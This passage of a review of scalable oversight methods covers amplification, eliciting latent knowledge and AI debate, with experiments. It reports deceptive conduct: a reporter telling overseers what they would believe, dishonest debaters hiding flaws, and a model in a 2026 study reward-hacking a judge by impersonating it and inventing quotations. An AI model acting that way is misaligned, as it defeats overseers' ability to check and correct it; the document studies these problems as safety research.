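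Zenil and colleagues see the same problem with the idea of an AI system that improves itself without limit. A fixed rule for winning is enough for chess, but a system that keeps expanding into new subjects would also have to improve the standards it uses to judge its work. If those standards come only from the system itself, it may become more consistent without getting closer to the truth.

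## Amplification: extending an overseer's thinking by splitting questions

When no automatic checker exists, a model that learns from its own work needs another standard, which for most useful work is a person's judgement. In iterated amplification, copies of the model help a person with questions that are too hard for them to judge alone. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed this method for tasks such as designing a city's transit system, where nobody can reliably evaluate a plan by looking at it and the real results take years to arrive.

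### How the loop works

The scheme needs an overseer and a model, which starts with random weights:

1. The overseer takes a question and thinks of a smaller question whose answer would help.
2. A copy of the model answers it. The overseer can then ask more subquestions, which may depend on the earlier answers.
3. The overseer combines the answers into an answer to the original question.
4. Training adjusts the model to give that combined answer directly.

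At first the model's replies are useless, so the overseer answers only questions that need no help. Once the model can imitate those answers, the overseer can use it for the easy parts of slightly harder questions, and the model then learns to answer those too. The overseer and the copies together stay a little ahead of the model, which is continually trained to match them. AlphaZero's training is similar, except that the rules of the game determine who won, while in amplification the only standard for a good answer is how the overseer splits questions and combines answers.

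An overseer comparing two transit designs might ask which is more useful, which costs more and what could go wrong with each. The first question splits into questions about capacity, delays and the people each route serves. Combining the answers requires value judgements, such as how much disruption during construction is acceptable. Christiano and colleagues hope that the model will learn these judgements along with the skills.

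Christiano and colleagues tested the loop on five artificial tasks, with a simple program in place of the person. In one task, a fixed rule rearranges 64 items, and the model must say where an item ends up after the rule is applied, say, 20 times. The program splits this into applying the rule 10 times and then 10 more. The models learned all five tasks almost as fast as models trained on correct answers. Ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers, while the loop used the splitting program only 6,000 to 24,000 times per task. This shows that the loop can work without an outside standard of correctness but, as they acknowledge, not whether people can split real questions.

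### A tree of people consulting people

Suppose the model imitates the overseer perfectly and the loop runs forever. Each copy then answers exactly as the overseer would with the help of further copies, which do the same. The result is a tree of people who can each consult more people. Researchers call this idealized process HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". Each person works for a limited time, perhaps an hour, and sees only one question and the answers to its subquestions.

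Each question passed down has to be smaller than the one it came from. If everyone passes the question on unchanged, nobody ever answers it. If a chain of questions leads back to an earlier one, the definition allows several outcomes, including a message that persuades everyone who reads it to repeat it.

The question of whether 8,633 is prime splits very well. The overseer can give the 24 trial divisions to 24 different people, none of whom needs to know what their division is for.

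### How errors grow

If each person asks three subquestions and there are four levels below the top, the tree has 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121 calls. Suppose each call is right 99% of the time when the answers it receives are right, and any error ruins the result. The whole tree then succeeds with probability 0.99¹²¹, or about 30%. A fifth level brings the number of calls to 364 and cuts the chance of success to under 3%.

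Checking and repetition can change this a great deal:

| How the tree of 121 calls handles errors | Chance that the final answer is right |
|---|---|
| It does nothing about them | 30% |
| A check catches and corrects nine in ten | 89% |
| Three people answer each question and the majority wins | 96% |
| The same, but half of all errors are ones that all three people make | 54% |

The last row matters most for language models, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes.

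The way a question splits also matters. If an overseer can still reach the right answer when one of the three sub-answers is wrong, errors hardly build up, and the final answer is right about 99% of the time however deep the tree is. An overseer might get this protection by asking for three separate estimates of the same cost, but the three subquestions would then cover no more of the original question than one would.

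Christiano and colleagues built checks into some of their tasks. To find the shortest path through a network, the program asked the model for the first stop and tested whether a direct link led there. If there was no link, it returned a question mark instead of a guess. Errors can also enter when the model imitates the combined answers. In the task with 64 items, the model was always less accurate than the combined answers it was imitating, and its mistakes then affected its answers to harder questions.

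A large tree also requires many calls. If each question splits into three, a tree with ten levels below the top takes 88,573 calls. Training avoids running the full tree by teaching the model to answer subquestions directly, while debate avoids it by having two models argue about a single branch.

### Knowledge the overseer cannot reach

Splitting can answer compute-limited questions that divide well, but not information-limited ones, because the tree contains only information its members already have or are given. Even in the artificial tasks, the program could get the true answers to certain basic questions, such as where the rule sends one item, from the problem's data instead of from the model.

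A modern language model starts with weights already trained on far more text than any person could read, so its copies may hold facts that the overseer lacks. A question can then be information-limited for the overseer but not for the model. The model could report the fact, but the overseer has to know whether to believe it.

Paul Christiano, who helped devise amplification, described this obstacle in 2020 and called it inaccessible information. Suppose developers train a model to predict what Alice will say. They can check its predictions by listening to her. To predict well, the model may form a detailed picture of what she is thinking, but nobody can directly check claims about her thoughts. That information is accessible only if people can check it themselves, or if a model trained on things they can check also reports it correctly.

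Training the model to give plausible, consistent answers about Alice's thoughts doesn't solve the problem, because a model could give whichever answer it predicts its trainers would find most convincing. Such a model would pass every test that an honest model passes, and might do better where the truth sounds unlikely.

*Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* gives an example from astronomy. People who had machine learning but not Newton's physics could train a network on a few hundred days of planetary positions. The network might predict the planets' movements very accurately without anyone learning the laws of motion.

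Christiano thought amplification could make up for differences in speed, size and experience between people and models. But he doubted that either amplification or debate would be enough on its own, because both would eventually require knowledge that no amount of splitting questions could produce. This would be dangerous if systems pursuing an easily measured goal could use all their knowledge, while people could use only the part they could check.

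### Eliciting latent knowledge

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with an imaginary vault, where an AI system operates the machinery to protect a diamond. The system's predictor forecasts what a camera will show after any sequence of actions. People rate the forecast videos, and the system carries out the actions that lead to the video they rated highest.

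Some actions might let a thief replace the diamond with a convincing fake. The video would look fine, but the predictor probably has to represent the swap to forecast the video correctly. A truthful answer to "Is the diamond still there?" would be enough for people to reject the plan.

One could train a reporter, an extra part that answers questions using the predictor's internal calculations. People can supply correct training answers only for simple cases, where they know what happened. A reporter that translates the predictor's picture of events into human terms would get all of those cases right, but so would one that works out what a person watching the video would believe. Their answers differ only when the swap is too subtle for people to notice, which is when the answer matters. If people made any mistakes in the training answers, the second reporter would score better because it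 would reproduce them.

Amplification could help by making the people harder to fool. Christiano, Cotra and Xu assume that it works as well as anyone could hope, so that AI assistants honestly help people run experiments and learn new ideas. They still object that people and their assistants might need far more computation than the predictor to gain the same knowledge, because they must learn through steps they understand, whereas the predictor learned through automatic adjustments to its weights. For instance, training a model that can explain why a protein folds into a certain shape may take much more computation than training one that only predicts the shape. If the people know less than the predictor, a reporter that imitates them will miss whatever they would miss.

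This argument is deliberately pessimistic. Christiano, Cotra and Xu reject a method if they can describe any plausible case in which it fails, so they don't claim that the gap will be large in practice. ARC, the research centre that published the report, describes the core difficulty as learning to translate between an AI's model of the world and a person's.

### Imitative generalization

Another proposal is meant to give the overseer the missing knowledge in a usable form. Barnes explains it in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* with an example about dog photos. People who don't know the breeds have a set of labelled photos in which every husky stands on snow. They want to label new photos, in which some huskies stand on grass. A network trained on the first set might learn that white pixels at the bottom of a picture mean "husky", since this rule fits every example.

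Imitative generalization instead searches for written instructions, z, that people find plausible and that lead them to the known labels. It looks for the z that maximises

log P(z) + Σ log P(y|x,z).

Here P(z) is the probability a person gives the instructions z before seeing the labels. P(y|x,z) is the probability the person would give the known label y for photo x if the instructions were right, and the sum runs over all the labelled photos. Nobody could read every candidate set of instructions, so models learn to imitate both judgements. People then use the highest-scoring instructions to label some of the new photos, and another model learns to imitate those labels.

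Suppose "a husky is a large, fluffy dog like a wolf" and the rule about white pixels fit the labelled photos equally well. If people consider the first 1,000 times more probable, it scores higher by log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. The photos supply outside information, and people who read the instructions learn things they could not have found by thinking alone.

Barnes calls this more of a research proposal than an algorithm. The small adjustments that train a network's weights don't work on words, so searching among possible long texts is hard. Written instructions containing everything a vision model knows would also be extremely long, although amplification might help people consult them. Some knowledge may also be hard to convey in words. Dog breeds are easier to learn from examples than from descriptions, and protein folding would be much harder to describe.

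The instructions could instead be a neural network with notes on what each part detects. This would spare people the low-level work, but the notes could be wrong. A part that detects snow would do just as well on the labelled photos if its note said "husky", so to catch the mistake, people would have to notice that ears, tails and fur had no effect on that part.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu add that the best way to predict what the vault's camera will show may not use any concept like "diamond" or "thief". People who adopted it could predict the video without being able to say whether the diamond was still there. The three researchers suggest that people who could inspect such a predictor might recognise how it corresponds to familiar things much faster than they could have discovered it themselves. But the researchers had no general method for telling whether a proposed correspondence was right.

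### Experiments with people

The research organisation Ought tested whether people can solve problems in small pieces. In *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, Goldhaber and Evans describe a trial from late 2018 with 103 volunteer programmers. Each worked on a mathematical programming problem for ten minutes, then left the code and notes for someone who had never seen the problem. A volunteer working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem. The volunteers started 40 problems, spent 48 hours in total and solved four.

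In the longest chain, 41 people worked on one problem, and a mistake in a single line of code was still there at the end. Finding it required understanding both the problem and the program, which was hard in ten minutes. One player recalled making the most progress when an earlier player had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for primes. The trial provides little evidence about trees, because each player inherited all the earlier work and many problems had only a few players. It also lacked a proper comparison with people working alone.

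A later experiment by Ought (2020) was closer to the proposal. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then supported the claim with smaller claims, and those with short quotations. A second expert chose quotations against the smaller claims. Each judge saw one step of the argument and estimated how likely it was to hold. Ought accepted a claim only if every step passed.

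Judges who saw only the main claim did no better than chance. With one layer of smaller claims, the method accepted 10 of 24 true claims and only 1 of 25 false ones. With quotations attached directly to the main claim, it accepted 9 true claims and 2 false ones, so the extra layer may not have helped. Ought also chose the cut-off for passing a step separately for each design, after seeing the data. At a more ordinary cut-off, the version with the extra layer accepted 9 false claims, partly because judges disagreed widely about the same step.

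In 8 of those 9 cases, the judges did not notice that key evidence was missing. One false claim described a film's characters as high-school activists. The quotations called them "kids" and "brats", which seemed to support the claim. Details scattered across the review showed the characters were older, but no short quotation could make that clear.

### Experiments with language models

Early language models had trouble with much simpler splits. EleutherAI, an open research group, had GPT-3 do arithmetic by breaking up expressions with brackets. The model made more mistakes as the expressions became more deeply nested, and more of its outputs had unbalanced brackets.

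*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) shows how far splitting can now go on a suitable problem. The task was a Tower of Hanoi puzzle, which involves moving discs between pegs, and it required just over a million moves. The system gave each move to a separate language model call. Any of these calls could go wrong, but short steps make it possible to correct errors before they spread.

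One way to reduce errors is to keep asking for the next move until one answer leads by a fixed number of votes. If each vote is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, a lead of three lets through about one wrong move in a million, which gives the whole run roughly a one-in-three chance of success. A lead of four raises that chance to 99% and takes about four votes per move. Because errors may not be independent, the system also discarded outputs whose structure suggested a mistake, particularly one other calls might share.

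A simple known rule gives the right move at every point in the Tower of Hanoi, so the experiment tested reliable execution, not whether a model can split a problem well. The survey *Test-time Scaling of LLMs* (2025) contrasts splits that people design with splits that models help to design. People can build in checks for known weaknesses, but a fixed list of subtasks can't adapt to each new case. When a model designs the split, an overseer has to judge the split as well as the answers, because correct answers to badly chosen subquestions can still support a false conclusion.

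*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) discusses splitting "fuzzy tasks", its term for tasks that people find hard to evaluate, into easier subtasks. People would judge the subtasks, and combining their judgements would give a judgement of the whole task. Developers could train a model on that judgement, or use it to test whether a model trained on some simpler substitute had learned the right thing. The million-step result is only weak evidence that this would work, because nobody has a rule for splitting a policy question into steps with clear right answers.

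### Whether all understanding splits

Splitting a text can lose meaning that its sentences convey only together. In Ought's reviews, for example, one paragraph described a film's heroine suffering a series of small indignities. No single sentence conveyed much about the film's quality, but the paragraph as a whole was clearly favourable. Under the more ordinary cut-off, the method rejected 12 true claims, and six of them had indirect or ambiguous evidence of this kind.

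Some critics think expertise in general works this way. In their view, a person's understanding includes countless small pieces of knowledge that stay in the background until something relevant comes up. An experienced engineer may therefore notice a flaw in a plan that nobody had thought to ask about. A worker in the tree answers its subquestion and then contributes nothing more, so the flaw comes to light only if somebody asks the right subquestion.

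Defenders reply that a person who studies a problem for years also does it a little at a time, relying on notes and intermediate results. The tree can do the same, because each question can depend on everything learned so far. Christiano and colleagues add that splitting doesn't have to be efficient. If ten copies do only 10% better than one, their answer is still worth imitating. The trained model also doesn't have to solve the problem in pieces, since it may learn to treat it as a whole.

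These replies work if splitting improves the answer at least a little in every round. They don't help when no set of subquestions improves the answer, because the model then has nothing better to imitate. Years of study also change the student, while someone in the tree has only an hour and whatever fits in a written answer. We don't yet know whether enough written answers can replace that kind of learning.

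For tasks that don't split easily, *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) proposes dividing the supervision among experts instead of the task. Each expert only has to rule out answers within one field. For example, a heart specialist may be sure that a patient's illness isn't heart disease without knowing what it is. Such judgements contain less information than a correct answer, but they can still train or test a model when no single expert can check the whole task.

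### The same loop in capability training

Developers may also use amplification simply to make models more capable. Forethought's essay on inference scaling suggests repeatedly distilling a reasoning model's answers into a new model. This would be iterated amplification with long chains of thought in place of the overseer and copies. According to the essay, progress might stop early, or each round might take too long or need a much larger network. Imitation can also lose much of the ability gained through amplification. For example, AlphaGo Zero's final network was rated 3,055 on its own and 5,185 with search.

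*Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) found that a similar loop made models significantly better at planning. Each new model learned from valid solutions produced by earlier versions. *ReSAIL* (2026) identified one way such loops can break down when agents are repeatedly trained on their own behaviour. In each round, a teacher uses hints that are available only in training, and a student learns to act without them. The student then becomes the next teacher, so the loop can break down if the student has lost the ability to use hints.

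These loops don't necessarily preserve an overseer's judgement. In Christiano's scheme, a person's way of splitting questions and combining answers defines what counts as a good answer, while in capability training a checker or users' choices may define it. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* warns that if users decide which outputs to keep, their choices act as a hidden reward that developers may struggle to control.

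An overseer could try to keep up by using each trusted model to supervise the next, slightly stronger one. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) study how many such steps give the best chance of success. Having too few leaves a large gap in ability at each step, while having too many adds chances to fail. In a made-up example, a single step succeeds 50% of the time. Two steps that each succeed 80% of the time give 64% overall, and four at 93% give 75%, but eight at 95% give only 66%.

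## Debate: two models argue before a weaker judge

Amplification can require an enormous tree of questions, and debate is meant to reach the same answer by following a single branch. Two models argue before an overseer, called the judge, and each looks for the weakest point in the other's case. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to train models on questions too hard for the judge to answer alone.

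### The rules of the game

Two debaters, usually copies of one model, see a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and the judge decides which debater gave the most true and useful information. Only the winner gets a reward. Training repeats this many times, much as AlphaZero learned by playing against itself. After training, developers can use a debater's first answer without running the debate.

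Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing a holiday. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debaters follow one line of objections until one of them has no reply, rather than listing every consideration about the two places. If both play as well as possible, that line is evidence about all the others, because a debater with a stronger objection would have used it.

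The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can settle whether this is true in a given setting. Their rules allow both debaters to give the same answer, so neither has to lie. Many later experiments assign the debaters opposite sides, so one always argues for something false.

### Narrowing a large claim to one step

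Suppose two debaters, Alice and Bob, disagree about how many primes are below 64. The right number is 18, but Alice says 19. In each round, Alice must split the disputed range in half and give a count for each half, and Bob picks the half whose count is wrong.

| Disputed range | Alice's count | Alice's counts for the halves | Half Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–63 | 19 | 11 and 8 | 32–63 |
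| 32–63 | 8 | 4 and 4 | 48–63 |
| 48–63 | 4 | 2 and 2 | 48–55 |
| 48–55 | 2 | 1 and 1 | 48–51 |
| 48–51 | 1 | 1 and 0 | 48–49 |
| 48–49 | 1 | 0 and 1 | 49 |

The judge only has to check that the halves add up in each round and that 49 is not a prime, since it equals 7 × 7. Alice can't hide a mistake by moving it between the halves, because if the total is wrong and the halves add up to it, at least one half must be wrong too. Doubling the range adds only one round, so a dispute about all the numbers below 2¹⁰⁰ would take 100 rounds, though no judge could count that far.

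Irving and colleagues turn this idea into a theorem by replacing the person with a program H that runs in polynomial time. Alone, H can answer only questions in the class P, which a computer can solve in polynomial time. If a model supplies a solution for H to check, the range grows to NP. With two debaters, Alice wins a question q if

∃x₁ ∀x₂ ∃x₃ … H(q, x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = 1,

which means that Alice has an opening statement x₁ such that, whatever Bob replies, Alice has a further statement, and so on until H sides with Alice. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debates with optimal play can decide every problem in PSPACE. This class contains everything a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of moves.

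Complexity theorists had already shown that one debater is enough to check any answer in PSPACE. In an interactive proof, a fast verifier does this by questioning a powerful prover that it doesn't trust. But Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that this result fails if the calculation consults a "black box", such as a person's judgement, that nobody can describe mathematically. Two competing provers avoid this problem, because one can point to the exact place where the other misreported what a person would say.

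The PSPACE theorem assumes that both debaters always find the best move, which could take more computation than any real model has. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) restates the result and argues that research on scalable oversight should focus on learning. Knowing that perfect debaters could show the judge the right answer is of little use if training doesn't produce such debaters.

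### Choosing which pixels to show

The only experiment in the 2018 paper used MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network that had learned to recognise digits from four or six lit pixels, chosen at random. The debaters were search programs that could see the whole image. One had to argue for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. They took turns revealing a lit pixel, and they couldn't misreport it. The judge then chose the answer that fitted the revealed pixels better. The table gives the percentage of images for which the right digit won:

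| Pixels revealed | Random pixels, no debate | Debate, liar may change its claim | Debate, liar must name a digit first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2 | 59.7 | 85.2 |
| 6 | 59.4 | 74.4 | 88.9 |

The judge saw the same number of pixels each time, and in the debates a liar had chosen half of them. The researchers tried all nine possible lies for each image and counted a failure if any of them worked, so the improvement in the last column isn't due to the judge having only two digits to choose from.

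The honest debater can choose pixels that help distinguish the two claimed digits. Suppose the image is a 7 and the liar says it is a 1. A random pixel will often fall on the long downstroke, which both digits have, so it hardly helps to tell them apart. The honest debater can instead reveal the far left end of the top bar. If 7s have a lit pixel there ten times as often as 1s do, that one pixel raises the judge's probability of a 7 from 50% to about 91%. The honest debater knows which difference to look for because the liar had to name its digit in advance.

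Lies worked best when the rules kept the honest debater from showing the evidence against them. The judge often believed a debater who claimed that a 5 was an 8. *AI safety via debate* suggests that this happened because the debaters could reveal only lit pixels, so the honest one couldn't show the dark gap where an 8 would have a stroke.

All the information about the digit came from the image, which the judge could not see. The debaters simulated 10,000 continuations per move to choose which small part of that information to show the judge. Planning similarly helps a player of twenty questions choose what to ask, but in the debate the side with the information does the planning.

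### What gives the judge a reason to believe

A debate can therefore give the judge the results of the debaters' computation, such as which half of a range contains a mistake, and evidence that only they hold, such as pixels. The data-processing inequality limits both, because the transcript can't carry more information about the right answer than the question, the debaters' weights and their private sources contain together. But the judge can't use this limit to decide whether to trust the transcript. Mutual information measures what a reader could learn if they already knew how often each kind of statement is true. A friend's report of a coin toss, for example, is useful only to a listener who has some idea how often the friend is right.

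When an experiment assigns the sides, each answer has a debater arguing for it whether or not it is true, so the judge learns nothing from the claims alone. The judge can learn only from differences in what the two sides can show. For this reason, as Irving and colleagues note, two debaters can't usefully argue about a coin toss if nobody ever reveals the coin.

Suppose two models debate whether the captain survives in a story the judge hasn't read. Either debater can assert anything, so an assertion leaves the judge at even odds. But suppose a program confirms that a quoted sentence appears in the story. If a debater could find a sentence suggesting survival in 90% of the stories where the captain lives and in 10% of those where the captain dies, the quotation raises the probability of survival from 50% to 90%. A genuine quotation can still mislead, as happened in Ought's experiment with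 film reviews, but an opponent who has read the story can quote the passage that corrects it.

A claim can also become believable without anyone checking it. *AI safety via debate* describes a game in which a person must decide whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog, and each of two debaters, Alice and Bob, may reveal only one pixel. Alice can say that a certain pixel is green without revealing it. If that is false, Bob can reveal the pixel and win, so if he lets the claim stand, the judge has a good reason to accept it. In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, the researcher Sam Bowman describes the aim as tracing each answer back to something that a person fully understood, with little deference to the model. But an opponent's silence is evidence for a claim only when the opponent would know if the claim were false and could show where.

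### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

A debater can know that an argument is wrong without being able to say where. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated-arguments problem in *Debate update* (2020), after testing debate with people in both roles.

They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Fast tests show that it isn't prime, but they don't reveal its factors, and nobody knows a practical way to find them. A dishonest debater can claim that the number has no prime factor below some X and none above it, and is therefore prime. The honest debater knows that at least one of these statements is false, but reliably picking a false one would amount to factoring the number. If the debate goes on to examine a true statement instead, the judge will find no error.

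Barnes and Christiano acknowledge that the judge in this example might learn to distrust that style of argument. They were more worried by debates about physics problems, in which dishonest debaters built long arguments by repeatedly adding a plausible claim that had perhaps an even chance of being false. The finished argument contained a few serious errors, but an honest opponent could say only that each step had a small chance of being wrong, which a dishonest opponent can also say about a long argument that is sound. If one of 1,000 steps is false, checking 100 at random finds it only 10% of the time, so the judge usually can't tell the two arguments apart.

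Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the honest debater can do only a polynomial amount of computation, the judge can trust only answers in the class MA, which are those with a written proof that a fast checker using random numbers could verify. They think many important decisions fall outside this class. An expert may be rightly 90% sure of something from long experience but unable to write an argument that a layperson could check step by step. They expect the same problem to limit amplification.

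### Writing out the whole argument

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras avoid obfuscation by requiring the debater who makes a claim to write out every step, so neither side can hide a mistake in a part that isn't spelled out. The opponent then points to one step, and the judge checks only that one.

This protocol is called doubly-efficient debate because it limits the work of both the honest debater and the judge. For a calculation of T steps, the honest debater needs time proportional to about T log T, even if the opponent has unlimited computation. The judge's time grows only with log T, and the number of human judgements stays constant. These limits require cross-examination, in which the judge and the debaters can question separate copies of each debater that can't see the rest of the debate. Copies of a lying debater would struggle to give consistent answers.

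People don't always agree, so another version of the theorem treats a human judgement as a probability. In one example, a debater reviewing research on caffeine and learning leaves out a study and predicts that three in four people would find a clear flaw in its method. If the opponent objects, the organisers ask a group of people, and the first debater wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to three quarters.

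This version also assumes that small errors in such predictions don't add up to a large one. If every prediction is off by at most 1 percentage point, the probability of the final answer must change by no more than K points. The number of human judgements grows with K², so the method saves effort only if K is much smaller than the square root of T.

The theorems also require a lot of the honest debater. It must be able to write a complete argument that people could check in full, given enough time. If the question calls for a solution, such as a plan, the theorem assumes the debater has already found it. The debater must also predict very accurately how people would judge any step, and the proof does not correct mistaken human judgements. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the version of an argument that people can check may be far too long to write, even when the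 model's own reasoning is short.

### Putting probabilities on the parts

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returns to debates that follow a single branch, but the opponent no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, splits a claim into parts. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each part is true. Alice then picks a part and bets that Bob's probability is too high or too low. The debate continues with that part until it reaches a question a person can judge.

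Suppose Alice claims that RSA-2048 is prime. She divides the possible values of its smaller factor into four ranges and asserts, for each range, that the factor isn't there. One of the four assertions must be false, but neither debater knows which. Bob can respond without factoring the number, by giving each assertion a 75% probability of being true. If Alice bets that one of them is more likely than that, she gains 25 points three times in four and loses 75 points the other time, so on average she gains nothing. The full rules also compare Bob's estimates from one round to the next.

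The theorem protects the judge from a dishonest prover, because an estimator with a moderate multiple of the prover's computation can keep a dishonest prover's average winnings low. It also guarantees that an honest prover can win against any estimator, on two conditions:

- **The prover knows the parts.** It must be able to answer correctly every question in its own breakdown of the problem.
- **The argument is stable.** If each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a probability ρε of changing, where ρ is a fairly small number.

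For example, suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. A quarter of those studies would have to be wrong before the majority changed, so ρ is 4. An argument that fails if any part is wrong has a ρ equal to the number of parts. The protocol rejects such arguments even when they are correct, because it can't tell them from obfuscated ones.

The guarantee requires much more computation as arguments get deeper. With d levels of splitting, an honest prover is guaranteed an average payoff of only 1/ρᵈ⁺¹. For a ρ of 4 and five levels, that is 1/4,096. To keep a dishonest prover's payoff below that, the estimator's computation has to scale with the square of 4,096, or about 17 million. The computation also includes a factor of 8 raised to the power q, where q is the number of parts in each split. That factor is 64 for two parts and about a billion for ten.

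The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the original theorem by changing the definition of stability. The result narrows the obfuscation problem to arguments that are unstable or have parts the prover can't answer. Nobody knows how many real questions have arguments without either fault.

### Judges who lack the text and judges who are only weaker

The theorems concern ideal debaters, so researchers have also tested whether debate helps real judges. Khan, Hughes and colleagues did this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), using hard two-choice questions about science-fiction stories. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo that had read the story argued for opposite answers. The judge hadn't read it, but a program marked which of the debaters' quotations appeared in the text.

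The comparison was consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer assigned at random while the judge asks questions. The table gives the judges' accuracy:

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Selecting the debaters' most persuasive arguments made the judges more accurate, but doing the same for the consultant, who had no opponent, made them less accurate. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that in an earlier experiment with people, many errors under consultancy arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. Khan and colleagues expect their own result to depend on the verified quotations, because without them a debater on the wrong side could have made up a different story.

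These judges lacked only the text. To find out whether debate also helps a judge who has all the evidence but reasons less well, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, ran nine sets of questions. In some, only the debaters could see an article. In others, on subjects such as mathematics, logic and science, everyone had the same information. In the main experiments, both debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro. The table compares debate with letting the judge answer alone:

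| Judge | Judge can't see the article | Judge has the same information |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, the weakest | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Slightly better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No clear difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, the same as the debaters | Better | Worse |

Letting the judge read the article worked better than any debate about it. So debate was a useful but imperfect way to pass on evidence, and it conveyed the benefits of better reasoning poorly or not at all. This is discouraging for scalable oversight, where the judge's main problem may be weaker reasoning. However, the models weren't trained to debate or to judge debates, so the experiment doesn't show how well debate would work with skilled debaters and judges.

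Kenton and colleagues also studied models that argue for the answer they think is right. A lone consultant convinced the judge about equally often whether that answer was right or wrong. When a second model argued the other side, the judge rejected many more of the wrong answers, but also rejected some right ones. Catching the wrong answers may matter more for training, because a model whose mistakes earn rewards will learn to repeat them.

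### Trials with stronger models

Later studies have looked for the conditions under which debate helps a judge who has all the evidence. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, used programming problems and visual logic puzzles. One model proposed a solution, and a critic agreed or disagreed with it. Compared with hearing only the proposer, debate raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points for three of five pairs of models and made no difference for the other two. (The score gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions.)

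Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's objections instead of summarising them. Even a weak judge can test an objection such as an input on which the program fails. In the three pairs where debate helped, the share of wrong solutions that the judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable improvement. Elasky and colleagues treat these conditions as a hypothesis because they tested only five pairs.

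Engels and colleagues compared debate with three other oversight games in 2025. Elasky and colleagues report that debate had the highest success rate in that study for a given gap in ability between the overseer and the more capable model it oversees. Success rates fell in all four games as the gap grew.

People may benefit from debate more than weak models do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people for five experiments on little-known developments in science and technology. Each person chose between two statements before and after reading material from Claude Opus 4.5. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it at around 50%. The gain from debate is modest, since guessing would give 50% and the researchers had arranged for about half of the participants to start with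 a false belief about the topic. A vote among several judges, weighted by confidence, was 65.3% accurate.

The results for AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. These judges already knew most of the answers, so they had few mistakes to correct and many right answers that a persuasive case for the wrong side could change. The debaters in this experiment had no tool for verifying quotations.

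The claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie also looks less secure when nobody refutes the lie. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that a single AI model, talking with people who were unsure of the answer, persuaded them of falsehoods as easily as of truths. It had more trouble misleading people who were already confident of the truth, but an overseer who needs help will often be unsure.

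### Training models to debate

All of these trials used models that had never trained on the game. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on mathematics problems. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which never saw the right answers. In the ordinary version, the model earned rewards whenever the judge accepted its solution. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic that earned rewards when the judge rejected the solution.

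Ordinary training soon taught the model to exploit the judge, which researchers call reward hacking. The model began inserting comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. This happened in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy stayed close to its peak:

| Training signal | Highest accuracy on new problems |
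|---|---|
| Weaker judge alone | 72.6% |
| Weaker judge after a debate | 74.7% |
| Automatic check against the right answer | 77.3% |

Debate therefore recovered about 45% of the gap between the judge and a perfect checker. Its stability is probably more useful than the extra two points, because without known answers developers can't tell when to stop training.

The game didn't reward honesty by itself. In early trials with no limit on length, the critic won almost every debate by writing long objections that impressed the judge. Limits of up to 150 words fixed this but may have kept critics from explaining subtle errors. Against an even weaker judge, critics invented quotations and claimed that the solver had misread the question. Letting the solver reply offset much of the damage.

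The researchers also tried rewarding the critic for convincing the judge of the truth, whichever side that was. The critic learned this slowly, although a separate test showed that the model could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones. The difficulty was therefore mainly in giving this judge a reason to believe the critic, not in what the critic knew. Because mathematics has definite answers, the experiment leaves open whether the same training would work for legal advice or policy, where judges have fewer ways to catch a bluff.

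### When neither debater knows

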